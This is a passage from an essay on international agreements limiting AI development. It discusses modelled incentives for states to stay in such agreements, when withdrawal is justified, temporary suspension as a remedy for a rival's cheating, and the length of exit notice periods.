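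They could also encourage members to stay by making membership more valuable, instead of relying only on a penalty for leaving. In Gan's model, an agreement under which both countries do the same amount of safety research, and let inspectors confirm it, remains worth keeping for about 25 months, compared with 19 without that term. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs.

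### When a state ought to leave

Members sometimes have good reason to leave an agreement. The limit might prove unnecessary, another member might be cheating, or the inspectorate might come to serve one country's companies. In such cases, a clause that made exit very difficult would protect a bad agreement. Finke warns that some groups might spend money to keep a limit in place after AI had become safe to develop, and companies that were ahead when the limit began would have an obvious motive to do so.

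Regular reviews would help if most members agreed that something was wrong. A single state with a justified complaint needs another remedy, and a temporary suspension is better than withdrawal. If the panel confirmed that a rival had broken the limit, the complaining state could stop complying for six months while keeping its seat and its inspectors. If the rival returned to compliance, the limit would bind the complaining state again without it having to rejoin.

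When a state is right and the panel is wrong, the state can still leave by the slow route, but four years is a long time to remain in a harmful agreement. A two-year notice period would reduce this problem, but a president who gave notice on the first day of a term could complete the exit halfway through it. The American cases cannot settle which period is better, because that depends on how dangerous the AI systems in question would be, which nobody yet knows.
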